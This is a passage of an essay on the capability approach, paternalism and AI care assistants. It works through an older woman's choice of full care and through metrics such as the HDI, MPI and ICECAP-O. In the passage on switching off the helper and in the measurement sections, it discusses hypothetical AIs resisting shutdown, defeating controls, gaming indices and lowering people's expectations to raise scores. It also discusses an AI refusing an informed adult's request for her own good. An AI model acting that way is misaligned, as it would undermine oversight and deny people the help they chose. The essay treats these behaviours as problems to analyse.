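Sparrow considers several ways an AI's friendliness might make its power acceptable. The AI might interfere only when this was in people's interests, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. It might first ask people what they wanted and listen to the answer. Sparrow replies that a government that listens to its citizens is still incompatible with their freedom unless they can remove it when its reasons fail to convince them. He doubts that people could remove a superintelligence, and if they couldn't, they would still survive at the machines' sufferance, as Minsky remarked.

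Engineers might instead make the AI incapable of wanting to act against people's interests. Sparrow questions whether such an AI would be an agent, and so whether it would be truly intelligent. Luck objects that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet nobody concludes that they aren't agents. Sparrow also argues that our relationship with a superintelligence would fail what Pettit calls the eyeball test, because nobody could look it in the eye as an equal, without fear or flattery.

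Luck replies by making the same argument about God. He assumes only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI. Such a being could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow it or look it in the eye as an equal. God would therefore dominate people too, so anyone whom Sparrow convinces should also want God not to exist. Luck expects this to trouble people who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe God does. But someone who finds the idea of a permanent, all-powerful supervisor unwelcome can accept the conclusion, so the analogy doesn't settle whether people should object to it.

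Luck therefore needs a separate argument that domination can be acceptable, and he gives one by comparing two imagined futures. In both, a superintelligence gives humanity technologies that slowly corrupt it, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although its AI dominates people. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom rather than as much freedom as possible. Optimal freedom is as much as they can have while a suitable agent remains able to stop them for the right reasons.

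Luck finds some support in parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents can't give children proper care and intimacy without some power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, and that they should therefore choose the least dominating arrangement that will work. Luck also accepts that some interference isn't worth the freedom it takes away. He would stop a parent who burned a child with a cigarette, but not one whose scolding was slightly too harsh.

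He concludes that a friendly superintelligence might well be very bad, but that the loss of freedom would not be the reason if the AI was the right kind of agent, one that left people as free as it could and interfered only when it should. He isn't particularly confident that it would be such an agent, but hopes he would not begrudge its existence if it were.

The alien example is weaker support than Luck needs. The AI in the better future protects third parties from a massacre, and hardly anyone thinks that freedom includes a right to commit one. Police also stop people from killing each other, and citizens can hold the police to account. The example gives no reason to let a machine overrule people for their own good, which is what full care does to Ana. The comparison with parents gives no such reason either. Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. Most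 parents also hope that their children will eventually manage without them, whereas two years of full care left Ana less able to manage on her own.

People would also have to judge an AI's goodness from its behaviour, whereas God is perfectly good by definition in the philosophical account that Luck uses. If they judged wrongly and couldn't remove the AI, they would have no remedy. So someone can accept that a perfectly good dominator would be harmless and still reject every actual candidate. Sparrow's argument, however, has trouble with differences of degree. If the mere ability to interfere makes people unfree, a superintelligence that never interferes and one that runs every household are equally objectionable, unless we also measure how much each could interfere and how easily.

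### Contesting, switching off and replacing the helper

Sparrow's own comparison with governments suggests that if citizens are free because they can challenge and remove those in power, then people who could do the same to their AI would not be its pets. This seems right for ordinary assistants, but each form of control works only under certain conditions.

For Ana to contest the assistant's decisions, someone other than the assistant must hear her complaint and be able to enforce the result. If the assistant judges its own case, she still depends on its goodwill, even when it reverses a decision. She must also be willing to complain, and like Pettit's disabled person, she might keep quiet if she thought a complaint would put her care at risk. The assistant might also persuade her, without overruling her, that she has nothing to complain about.

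An off switch gives Ana more power only if she can live adequately without the assistant. After two years of full care she could not, so the switch would give her little control. She therefore has a reason to keep up her skills even if she never wants to cook again, although a reliable human helper or a second machine would do nearly as well.

Being able to replace the assistant solves that problem. With several independent suppliers, she does not need to please any one of them, much as an employee with other job offers does not need to flatter the boss. She would have to be able to take her records and settings with her. If all the assistants ran on one company's model, she would still depend on that company after switching.

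A capability standard doesn't automatically protect any of these powers. London and Heidari's model counts the assistant as one of Ana's resources, so a system instructed to enlarge her capability set would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Any measure of people's power that counts the machine's help has the same flaw. One repair is to list the ability to dismiss the assistant as a basic capability with its own threshold, so that gains in Ana's other capabilities couldn't compensate for losing it.

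Individual switches also don't work for a system that serves everyone at once. If an AI ran the electricity grid, one person who turned it off would cut off everyone else. Begon's account of collective control fits this case better. She compares two rulers who each give their people schools and hospitals. One keeps power over the services, while the other hands them to an independent body. Pettit would count the second ruler's people as free, since the ruler can no longer take anything away. Begon thinks they still lack something, because they never had a say in which services to set up. On her view, a group should decide together on matters that unavoidably affect all its members, and being ignored is an insult in a way that being outvoted is not.

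She limits what the group may decide. The people affected must make the decision, and each of them must keep some control over the central parts of their own life. A majority could therefore require a harmless vaccine that works only if most people have it, but probably not one that left half the people who took it infertile. By the same reasoning, a majority could put an AI in charge of the grid, but could not let it make everyone's household decisions.

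All of this assumes that the machine can't defeat the controls, which Sparrow doubts in the case of a superintelligence. If it could disable the switch, win every argument and outmanoeuvre every court, people would have these powers, including the right to remove it, only because it chose to respect them. Sparrow's objection is therefore much weaker against a system that people can actually overrule, but it still applies fully to one that merely lets them overrule it, however benevolent that system is.

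## When promoting capabilities is itself paternalist

An off switch, an outside complaints body and a rival supplier would all help Ana against an assistant that overruled her, but they wouldn't remove its reasons for doing so. A capability standard can supply such reasons. If an AI's objective is to keep people able to cook, walk and manage their money, it has a reason to overrule someone who would rather do none of these things.

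The usual reply is that people may leave their opportunities unused, as Nussbaum illustrated with the Amish and the vote. *Capabilities for All?* (Begon 2017) quotes her version of the rule, that "capability to function, not actual functioning, should be the goal". An assistant that followed this rule would make sure Ana had a working kitchen and a shop that delivered, but would not comment on her living on toast.

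### Exceptions that spread

Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, considers a capability theory paternalist to the extent that it requires governments to promote particular functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities. Capability theorists tend to say that this will happen only in exceptional cases. From Nussbaum's discussion of the exceptions, Claassen derives five categories of functioning that a capability theory more or less has to promote. He argues that some of these categories may expand so much that promoting functionings would no longer be exceptional.

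Nussbaum's exceptions are already broad. According to Begon, she is sometimes willing to let governments promote health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason directly, even for adults. She regards health as good in itself, whether or not anyone chooses it, and this supports safety rules and laws against risky activities such as drug use. She would also often intervene when adults, apparently without coercion, want to permanently give up a major capability, and for this reason she would prohibit practices such as voluntary slavery, suicide and female genital cutting.

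Some of these interventions are more paternalist than others, because paternalism depends partly on the reason for a rule. If an assistant refused to let Ana drive after her eyesight failed, it would mainly be protecting other people. A ban on selling bad fish restricts the fishmonger, and hardly any customer wants bad fish. But a law that stops an informed adult from taking a drug, for that adult's own sake, is plainly paternalist.

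An AI could easily stretch the exception for health, since food, drink, sleep, exercise and nights spent beside a sick friend all affect health. A government can inspect restaurants and tax cigarettes to promote health, but it isn't in Ana's kitchen at eleven at night, as a household assistant is. Even an assistant told only to preserve her ability to cook would soon have a reason to make her practise.

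Claassen thinks three things will decide whether this tendency stays in check. One is how high a theory sets its thresholds. Huang and Vishnoi's model of skills that fade without practice gives a rough idea of what a threshold could demand. With the rate of fading they use for illustration, anyone who wants to hold a skill at level *k* has to do this share of the task without help:

2*k* / (1 + *k*)

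A threshold of 0.5 would require Ana to cook two dinners in three, and even a threshold of 0.2 would require one in three. The length of the list matters too, because maintaining twenty skills like cooking would take up most of her week.

The remaining issue is how much help people are entitled to when they have lost a capability through their own choices. Suppose Ana stops cooking, loses the skill, and later wants it back. If she is entitled to as much help as she needs, whoever pays for it has a reason to stop her from losing the skill. If she is entitled to none, nobody has that reason to interfere, but she could lose the skill for good after a few years without practice.

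### Valuing freedom whatever its content

In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, Carter (2014) traces the problem to the way capability theorists relate capabilities to functionings. He examines three accounts of this relationship, each paternalist to a different degree, and finds that theorists seem to move back and forth between them. They emphasise capabilities to avoid paternalism, but return to functionings to avoid fetishism, which here means valuing opportunities without regard to what people get from them. Nussbaum, for example, says that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people never used them.

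Even the least paternalist of these accounts, discussed in a passage that Begon quotes, faces this difficulty. It requires only that people have certain capabilities, but somebody must select those capabilities from a list of functionings. Ana may decide not to cook, but someone else has already decided that being able to cook is worth preserving for her and that, say, being able to play poker is not.

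Carter therefore proposes that freedom has value whatever it is a freedom to do. He argues that only this view removes all paternalism, and that nothing in the capability approach itself gives theorists a reason to reject it. In practice, a government would as far as possible give a disabled person money instead of an operation to restore basic mobility, and let the person decide how to spend it. The freedom to do things that others consider dysfunctional would also have value.

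Begon agrees that such freedoms deserve more emphasis, but she thinks people are entitled to specific capabilities, not to as much capability as possible. On her view, someone with a health problem should have several kinds of treatment to choose from, but this doesn't entitle them to take the cost of treatment in cash and buy a Stradivarius.

Carter's account has another problem if an AI adopts it as an objective. The AI would no longer care what Ana did with her freedom, only how much of it she had. By most measures, full care leaves her with less freedom, since she loses the options that depend on her own skills. An AI that maximised her freedom would therefore have a reason to refuse her full care, even if it had no opinion about the value of cooking. A government that hands out money doesn't face this problem, because it can let people spend the money without having to keep their bank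 balances high. People also need to be able to give up some freedom for something they want more.

### Who decides what Ana has reason to want

Carter objects to judging people's options for them. The economist Robert Sugden makes a related complaint, that Sen's phrase "reason to value" might allow someone else to judge people's desires. *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire* (Sugden 2006) compares Sen with John Stuart Mill. Both believed that freedom is an important part of well-being, and both recognised that desires may be a poor guide to well-being because they adapt to circumstances. Sen responded by tying well-being to the freedom to choose what one has reason to desire, whereas Mill would let people act on whatever desires they have, provided they don't harm anyone else.

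*Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2011) explains Sugden's worry that Sen's response would let society, or a theorist, judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty on that basis. Sugden cites Nussbaum's work as evidence. Qizilbash accepts the criticism on a narrow reading of Sen's approach, but thinks it has less force on a broad one. He adds that Sen would also criticise the narrow version for leaving too little room for liberty. He also defends Nussbaum, who in his view follows Mill in letting people act on any desire that doesn't harm others. Her support for drug laws is hard to reconcile with this.

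Jansson (2016) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that Sen can't avoid taking a view of the good life, even if he leaves every decision to the people concerned. Sen wants them to decide what they have reason to value through reflection and scrutiny. But this assumes that deliberation is valuable, and no deliberation has established that. Someone who prefers to live by habit or do what a priest says may not share the assumption.

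The narrow reading is the more worrying one for an AI. Human readers can interpret "reason to value" in light of Sen's extensive writing on liberty and public discussion, but an engineer who turned the phrase into a training objective would probably keep only the part about expanding valuable options. The result would be close to what Sugden fears, except that an AI, rather than a theorist, would decide what people have reason to value.

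### Control over areas of life

Begon tries to remove the paternalism while keeping a list of capabilities. She suggests asking which areas of life people need to control, instead of which functionings they need to be able to achieve. Nussbaum's list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction under bodily integrity. Begon objects that asexual people, who feel no sexual desire, cannot have this capability, and many of them don't miss it. Some autistic people likewise have difficulty with the social interaction Nussbaum describes under affiliation, but think their lives are going well.

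Offering such people an optional cure would give them the capability in a sense, since they could take the cure and then function as Nussbaum describes. Begon doesn't object to the offer, only to justifying it by saying that a dignified life requires the functioning. That justification ranks people who lack the functioning below everyone else, which Nussbaum herself calls "expressive subordination". Begon gives the example of a state explaining to an atheist why it protects religious expression. The state would insult the atheist by saying that every dignified life includes the opportunity for worship, but not by saying that worship matters in some reasonable lives.

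On Begon's account, a deaf person is entitled to control over their sensory experience. That might include a cochlear implant, but also education in a suitable medium, translators and visible traffic signals. Similarly, the capability for bodily health becomes the power to make decisions about one's own health, including decisions most people would call unhealthy.

For Ana, the relevant area is food. Begon describes control over it as choosing how, or whether, to be nourished. Someone who can't cook still has this control if their decisions about food are carried out. An assistant that followed Begon would therefore have no reason to press cooking lessons on Ana, who has disliked cooking for fifty years, or to treat her as deficient. But it would have grounds to object if a machine decided her menus and ignored her complaints.

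Some of Carter's objection still applies. Begon concedes that people can identify the important areas only by considering the valuable things someone might do in them. She would settle the details of the list by consulting people with varied needs and abilities, and would revise it when necessary. This makes the list more inclusive, but someone still has to write it.

Begon's account also allows people to use their control to choose a life in which they hardly exercise it. If Ana wanted to live like a pampered pet, the account would give nobody grounds to stop her for her own good. Begon accepts this, saying in a footnote that autonomy matters only as a way for people to pursue their own conception of the good, and that nobody has to keep their autonomy over time. Perfectionist liberals, who think an autonomous life is better, may reject her view for this reason. Her doctoral thesis, *Policy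 Without Paternalism* (Begon 2013), tests a strictly anti-paternalist version of the approach against voluntary slavery and voluntary amputation.

### When interference is justified

Most people accept a little paternalism towards competent adults. London and Heidari adapt an example from the philosopher Goldman in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants the uptown A train, but is so absorbed in the conversation that they board a downtown train. The other steps aboard and drags them off by the hand. The traveller is annoyed until they learn that it was the wrong train.

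London and Heidari think such interference is justified only if it meets four conditions:

- The helper knows what the person would choose if they were able to make an informed and considered choice.
- The person is unaware of some fact that would lead them to choose what the helper is trying to bring about.
- The helper has no way to tell them in the circumstances, so they can't make the choice themselves.
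- The burden of the interference is no greater than the risk to the person of missing out on that result.

Dragging the friend off the train meets all four conditions. Stopping the whole train, or injuring the friend to keep them from boarding, would fail the last. Interference that fails any of the conditions is unjustified. London and Heidari imagine someone who buys a monitoring system for an older relative because they care more about the relative's safety than privacy. If the relative would rather have privacy, the buyer is acting on the wrong person's values. By contrast, a car that brakes when its driver is distracted could meet the conditions, since there may be no time for a discussion.

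Mill discussed a similar case. Qizilbash (2021), in *Reconciling the Liberal Tradition in Normative Economics*, quotes his remark that anyone may seize a person who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, Mill would only warn the person, unless they were a child, delirious or too agitated to think clearly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested broadening this exception to many other choices that don't serve people's welfare. Qizilbash doubts that Mill would have agreed.

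### A system that predicts people well

Mill's main argument against interference is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else. Qizilbash identifies this as one of the foundations of the liberal tradition in economics. The argument works well against officials, who know little about most of the people they govern, but less well against an assistant that has listened to Ana for two years, paid her bills and learned what puts her in a bad mood. Mill also argued that other people, apart from close friends and relatives, have only a slight interest in how someone's life goes. An AI built to care only about Ana's good would be another exception.

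London and Heidari's conditions suggest that a system should interfere less often as its predictions improve. Better prediction helps it know what Ana would choose, but it must also have no chance to tell her what she is missing, and a system that can see a mistake coming usually has more time to mention it. If it can tell on Monday that she will take the wrong train on Friday, it should tell her on Monday. Interference is then justified mostly in emergencies and when she can't take in a warning.

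Accurate predictions can also lead to many wrong interventions. Suppose Ana makes 10,000 choices, 100 of which go against her considered values. A system that correctly classifies 99% of each kind of choice will catch 99 of those 100, but it will also wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. If it intervenes every time it flags a choice, half of its interventions will be mistaken. London and Heidari expect such errors to be common, because people tend to be poorly calibrated about one another's values. They say explicitly that they do not recommend paternalistic AI systems.

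In the train example, the helper can point to the sign on the train. Many of an AI's claims would be harder to check. Suppose the assistant tells Ana it predicts she will regret full care within two years, and she doesn't believe it. If disbelief counts as ignorance, the assistant can claim that she is still unaware of a fact and that it has no way to inform her. It could then satisfy two of the conditions whenever it failed to convince someone. To prevent this, the conditions have to count a person as informed once she has understood a warning, even if she rejects it. Her later agreement wouldn't settle the matter either, since the assistant may itself have changed her mind.

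### Ana asks for full care

Suppose Ana knows all this. She has read about how skills fade, visited two friends who have full care and thought about it for a month. She isn't ill, frightened or under pressure from her family. She tells the assistant that she has cooked and done accounts for fifty years, is tired of both, and would like it to run everything from now on.

If the assistant refuses for her own good, it fails London and Heidari's conditions, because she has made an informed and considered choice that no missing fact would change. A refusal for other reasons need not be paternalist. A human cook might turn her down to keep evenings free, and a company might decide that full care costs too much. A refusal also matters more if every supplier follows the same capability standard, because she then can't go elsewhere for the life she has chosen.

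If the assistant agrees, two years later she can't cook or manage money without help. Her position is much like that of Wozniak's dog, except that she asked for this arrangement. Whether her consent makes this acceptable depends largely on what happens if she changes her mind.

Simple permission follows most directly from Begon's account. It treats Ana as an adult and avoids having an AI decide which adults are serious. But it gives the greatest weight to a decision she made on one day, when she could still have chosen otherwise. If she wants her old life back at 77, telling her that she agreed to this at 74 won't help her.

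A designer could instead allow full care only while the choice is reversible. In *Policy Without Paternalism*, Begon explains Nussbaum's distinction between internal and combined capabilities, which helps show what this requires. An internal capability is a developed ability, such as knowing how to keep accounts. A combined capability is that ability plus the outside conditions for using it, such as access to the bank account. Ana can get her passwords back the day after she hands them over, but if she forgets how to keep accounts, a right to cancel the service won't restore the skill. The choice may be easy to reverse in the first month and very hard to reverse in the third year, without any clear sign of when that changed.

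The obvious remedy is to require Ana to maintain some minimum abilities. If these include cooking and accounts, the assistant has to drill a woman who has asked to be left alone, and judging by the earlier figures, it would have to do so often. A narrower minimum would be much easier to defend. It might require only that Ana understands what the assistant does for her, can speak privately to someone outside the house, and knows how to end the arrangement. These abilities take little practice, and without them she couldn't consent to continue. Nussbaum's concern about permanently signing away a major capability also applies more clearly to these abilities than to cooking.

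Another answer is to ask for her consent again every year. This respects her more than compulsory practice does. But Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both, and when Ana signs up, she has never lived under full care. After several years of it, she may barely remember living without it, and her wants may have narrowed to what it provides. Her answer would be most informative after a few weeks, when she knows what full care is like and can still cook. For later renewals, she could spend a month with the on-request assistant before deciding, and someone other than the assistant should ask for her consent.

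If Ana objected to the month, imposing it would be paternalist. But she could agree to it in advance, and the assistant would then be holding her to her own decision. London and Heidari accept restrictions that people place on themselves to guard against something they foresee, such as software that disconnects scam calls or blocks purchases of gift cards after a suspicious message. They stress that the person must initiate the arrangement and that its restrictions must be limited in duration and extent. A month each year seems limited enough, but a lifetime of accountancy lessons would not be. Ana should still be able to cancel the month after a short delay, since otherwise her earlier decision would override what she wants now.

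The best arrangement is probably to offer Ana full care with a trial period, the narrow minimum of abilities, and an annual month off that she can decline when she signs. The supplier could also be required to help her relearn skills or move to another provider if she left. That would make the supplier responsible for most of the work of keeping her choice reversible. It would probably make the service more expensive, but it wouldn't require Ana to do anything.

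Some people will decline every optional safeguard, and a competent adult who understands the risk of later regret should be allowed to. Mill argued that when a bridge might be dangerous but isn't certain to be, we should warn a person about to cross it but not stop them. Later regret is also uncertain, so his reasoning would support only a warning here. A capability standard that avoids paternalism will therefore let some people become as dependent on AI as pets are on their owners, if they choose to.

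But Ana's consent covers only her own life. If most of her neighbours also chose full care, the local cookery classes might close and human helpers might become hard to find. People who had never agreed to full care would then find it harder to live without it. A government could address this without judging what is good for Ana, for instance by paying to keep the classes open for anyone who wanted them.

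## What development economics learned about measuring capabilities

Every safeguard on Ana's full care depends on someone being able to tell what she can still do. Development economists have faced the same problem for whole countries and have mostly had to rely on household surveys. These surveys record what people do and have, but capabilities also include what people could have done and didn't.

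A survey of behaviour would record the same entry for Sen's two hungry people, one fasting and one starving. The fasting person's capability set includes eating and the starving person's doesn't, but both go without food, so recording their behaviour more carefully doesn't distinguish them.

How well behaviour indicates capability depends on how many people use an opportunity when they have it. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people can get enough food, and 99% of those 800 eat enough. Of the 208 people who don't eat enough, 8 could, so a researcher who counts all 208 as deprived is wrong about 4% of them. Now suppose 800 of 1,000 older people can cook, and 60% of those 800 do. Of the 520 who don't cook, 320 could, so the same method is wrong about 62% of them. Behaviour is therefore a good guide to capability for things that nearly everyone does if they can, such as eating and keeping their children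 alive, but a poor guide for cooking.

AI assistants make what people do a worse guide to what they can do. If 800 of 1,000 people can cook, but machines cook so well that only 5% of those 800 still do, a survey will find 40 people who cook. If half of the 800 then forget how, and 5% of the rest still cook, the survey will find 20. A fall from 4% to 2% would attract little attention, although 400 people would have lost the skill.

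One remedy is to ask people why they go without. In *Poor Britain* (1985), Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley asked people who lacked something, such as a warm coat, whether they didn't want it or couldn't afford it. If the answers are accurate, this separates people who choose to go without from people who have to. But someone who has been poor for decades may sincerely say they don't want a holiday, and after two years of full care Ana may say the same about cooking.

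### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), the best-known measure inspired by the capability approach, mostly avoids these questions. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. Its creator, the economist Mahbub ul Haq, wanted a single number that could compete with national income for attention. Sen helped design it, although he had doubted that one number could capture anything so complicated.

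UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the formula. UNDP chooses a minimum and a maximum for each component, and converts a country's figure into an index between 0 and 1:

index = (actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For income, it takes the natural logarithm of all three figures first, because an extra dollar probably does less for people's capabilities when they already have plenty. It averages the two schooling indices to get one for education, and then takes the geometric mean:

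HDI = ∛(health × education × income)

India is a convenient example because its Human Development Index has just reached 0.700, the start of UNDP's "high" category. The figures for 2025 come from *India's entry into high human development category follows 35 years of steady gains*, by the news agency IANS (2026). The table uses the goalposts from the 2025 technical notes.

| Component | India | Minimum | Maximum | Index |
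|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 72.5 years | 20 | 85 | 0.808 |
| Schooling a child can expect | 13 years | 0 | 18 | 0.722 |
| Average schooling of adults | 7.3 years | 0 | 15 | 0.487 |
| Income per head | $10,332 | $100 | $75,000 | 0.701 |

The education index is 0.604, the average of 0.722 and 0.487. The HDI is then ∛(0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701) = 0.699. Rounding in the inputs can explain the difference from the published 0.700.

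UNDP describes each index as a proxy for capabilities. Income is a resource, and the other components measure what people have achieved. The indices are reasonable proxies in a country where people who die young or leave school early rarely chose to. They would be of little use for comparing Ana's assistants, since neither changes how long she went to school.

An AI told to maximise India's HDI would get a perfect score once life expectancy reached 85, children could expect 18 years of school, adults averaged 15 and income per head was $75,000. Machines could run everyone's life in such a country without lowering the score. The AI would also find shortcuts. Adding 0.01 to India's education index raises the HDI by 0.0039, compared with 0.0029 for the same gain in health, because the HDI is a geometric mean and rises most when the lowest index improves. Adults' average schooling rises slowly,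 since most adults have left school for good. But children's expected schooling depends on enrolment, so the AI could raise it quickly by registering every child at a school, whether or not anyone taught them.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Years of schooling normally go with learning because the parents and governments who pay for school want children to learn, but an optimiser whose only target is years of schooling need not preserve that connection.

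The World Bank's Human Capital Index adjusts schooling for learning by multiplying expected years of school by a country's test score and dividing by 625, a benchmark for advanced achievement. In the 2020 edition, India's 11.1 expected years and score of 399 gave 7.1 learning-adjusted years. The adjustment removes the reward for enrolling children without teaching them, but drilling them for the test would still raise the figure.

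People exploit measures too. In 2021 the World Bank abandoned *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries by how easy they make it to run a company, after investigators found irregularities in the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. An AI could exploit measures far more than people do, without altering any data.

### The price of a year of life

Until 2010, UNDP calculated the HDI as the arithmetic mean of three indices, as described in *Calculating the human development indices*, one of its older guides. With this method, a high score on one index can fully make up for a low score on another. A country with indices of 1, 1 and 0.1 would get 0.70, whereas the geometric mean gives it 0.46. If one of the indices measured control over one's own life, the arithmetic mean would let a benevolent AI make up for people's loss of control with gains in health and money. The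 geometric mean would still allow this but would require larger gains.

Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's research department, objected to the new formula because of the trade-offs it implies. Any index that combines income with life expectancy puts a price on a year of life, namely the extra income that would keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. For small changes, if *y* is income per head and *L* is life expectancy, today's goalposts give these prices:

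- Arithmetic mean: *y* · ln(750) / 65
- Geometric mean: *y* · ln(*y*/100) / (*L* − 20)

With the arithmetic mean, a year of life is worth about 10% of average income in every country below the income ceiling, but with the geometric mean, the percentage depends on how far the country is above the two minimums. The table shows both percentages for India and for Benin, which is UNDP's worked example.

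| | Income per head | Life expectancy | Price with arithmetic mean | Price with geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin, 2023 | $3,806 | 60.8 | $388 | $339 |
| India, 2025 | $10,332 | 72.5 | $1,052 | $913 |

Under the geometric mean, the price of an extra year of life falls to zero as income approaches the minimum. In 2010 UNDP set the minimum at $163, and Zimbabwe's income per head was $176. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, calculated that an extra year of life was worth $0.51 in the index for Zimbabwe and $8,800 for Qatar. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) points out that if Zimbabwe had adopted a policy that raised income by 52 cents a head and shortened lives by a year, UNDP would have recorded an improvement in human development.

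Francisco Rodríguez defended the index. According to Ravallion, he argued that these prices were irrelevant to the HDI and that even calculating them was incorrect. But Rodríguez also praised the new formula for no longer treating the components as perfect substitutes. Ravallion replied that substitution is a matter of trade-offs, so anyone who cares about one must care about the other. This seems right, and it applies with more force to an AI, which would act on the trade-offs even if its designers had never thought about them. With India's current figures, a policy that shortened everyone's life by a year and raised income by $1,000 per person would increase the HDI. A minister would probably reject that policy, but an AI whose only objective was to raise the HDI would adopt it.

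By contrast, the new index seems to overvalue schooling. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that it valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. By the method above, the index values an extra year of schooling for the average Indian adult at about $2,600, nearly three times as much as an extra year of life.

Ravallion preferred an index proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which averages a power of each component, such as its square root. This also discourages lopsided development, but it implies more sensible trade-offs between components. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano, 2017) also finds that Chakravarty's indices have better trade-offs, but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. Designers who check only whether an objective ranks a few familiar cases correctly could therefore miss the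 trade-offs it implies at the margin.

National averages also hide inequality. UNDP publishes an inequality-adjusted version of the HDI that multiplies each component by the ratio of its geometric mean to its arithmetic mean across the population. For 2023, this reduced Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437. But UNDP takes its data on health, schooling and income from different sources, so it cannot tell whether the same people are badly off in all three. An AI could concentrate every disadvantage on one group, and the adjusted index would not reflect the overlap.

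### Counting deprivations

Sabina Alkire and James Foster solved this problem in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011) by starting with individuals or households. UNDP and Alkire's research centre at Oxford use their method for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI).

The method has two cutoffs. The first determines whether a household is deprived in each indicator, for example because it cooks with wood or dung. Of the MPI's ten indicators, nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling and school attendance each have a weight of 1/6, while cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets each have a weight of 1/18. A household's score is the sum of the weights of its deprivations, and it counts as poor if its score is at least 1/3, the second cutoff.

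The share of people who are poor is the headcount *H*. The average score among the poor is the intensity *A*. The index is their product:

MPI = *H* × *A*

Suppose a village has four households of equal size.

| Household | Deprived in | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Nutrition, cooking fuel, sanitation, housing | 6/18 | Yes |
| Moyo | Nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling, cooking fuel, sanitation, electricity | 12/18 | Yes |
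| Khan | School attendance | 3/18 | No |
| Lee | Nothing | 0 | No |

Half the people are poor, and their average score is 9/18, so the MPI is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the Moyos also lost their clean water, the headcount would stay the same but the MPI would rise to 0.264. Alkire and Foster included intensity because otherwise a government could ignore poor people who were getting poorer.

An AI told to minimise the MPI would start with the Silvas. A clean stove would bring their score down to 5/18, below the cutoff, and lower the MPI by 0.083. Giving the same stove to the Moyos, who are twice as deprived, would lower the MPI by only 0.014. Once the Silvas had their stove, the AI would have no reason to help the undernourished person in their house, and it would never have had a reason to get the Khans' child into school. A human aid agency under pressure to show results has the same incentive.

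The second cutoff causes this problem, and a capability standard could do without it. London and Heidari's set of adequate lives requires a person to reach the threshold for every capability, so anyone with even one deprivation would count, including the Khans' child. But this rule would put a family with one missing item in the same category as the Moyos, so an evaluator would still need the score to see who was worst off.

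The MPI mostly covers things that nearly everyone wants, so its indicators are fairly good evidence of capability. It has been useful for tracking severe poverty. *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, a UNDP press release from December 2026, reports that the number of people in multidimensional poverty has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010. Ana's household would score 0 on the MPI with either assistant.

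### Asking people what they are able to do

Other researchers have tried to ask about opportunities directly. Joanna Coast and colleagues in Britain developed a family of short questionnaires called ICECAP, mainly to help health services judge whether treatments and social care are worth their cost. They based the version for older people, ICECAP-O, on interviews in which older people described what mattered to them. Its five questions, each with four possible answers, cover love and friendship, worry about the future, doing things that make one feel valued, enjoyment, and independence. Respondents report what they can have or are able to do, so someone who sees few friends by choice can still give the top answer.

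To weight the answers, the researchers showed older people sets of five statements and asked which was best and which was worst. They scaled the results so that the top answers add up to 1 and the bottom answers to 0. The table applies these British weights to answers Ana might give.

| Question | On-request assistant | Full-care assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Love and friendship | All she wants: 0.25 | All she wants: 0.25 |
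| The future | A little concern: 0.11 | No concern: 0.18 |
| Feeling valued | Many things: 0.18 | A few things: 0.13 |
| Enjoyment | A lot: 0.16 | All she wants: 0.17 |
| Independence | Complete: 0.21 | In a few things: 0.11 |
| Total | 0.91 | 0.84 |

ICECAP-O ranks the on-request assistant higher, as a capability measure should, but one answer can reverse the ranking. After two years of full care, Ana might call herself completely independent because she no longer has to ask her neighbours for anything. Her total would then be 0.94. An AI told to maximise the score could encourage this way of talking about independence much more easily than it could teach her to cook again.

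Two of the other questions ask whether people can have all the friendship and enjoyment they *want*. Someone who has stopped wanting company can truthfully say they have all they want, so an assistant could get the top score on both questions by lowering people's expectations. Coast and colleagues checked that the scores varied as expected with factors like health and social contact. This is useful evidence that people understand the questions, but it doesn't show that the answers would stay accurate if an assistant were trying to raise the scores.

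The Oxford Capabilities questionnaire, or OCAP, is broader. Paul Anand and colleagues wrote more than sixty indicators based on Nussbaum's list and used them to survey about a thousand adults in Britain. In *The Development of Capability Indicators* (2009), they reported that indicators from many areas of life were associated with higher life satisfaction, even after they controlled for personality. Other researchers have since produced shorter versions, such as OCAP-18 for public health and OxCAP-MH for people with mental illness.

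Life satisfaction is an awkward check on a standard that exists partly because people can be satisfied with very little. A capability measure would look invalid by this test unless it closely tracked satisfaction, in which case it would be redundant. Controlling for personality corrects for people who are cheerful about everything, but not for people whose expectations have adapted to their circumstances. Sen gives an example in *Health: perception versus observation* (2002). People in Kerala, where life expectancy was the highest of any large Indian state, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, where it was much lower. Education and good clinics had taught Keralans to recognise when they were ill, so an AI that minimised reported illness would prefer Bihar's conditions to Kerala's.

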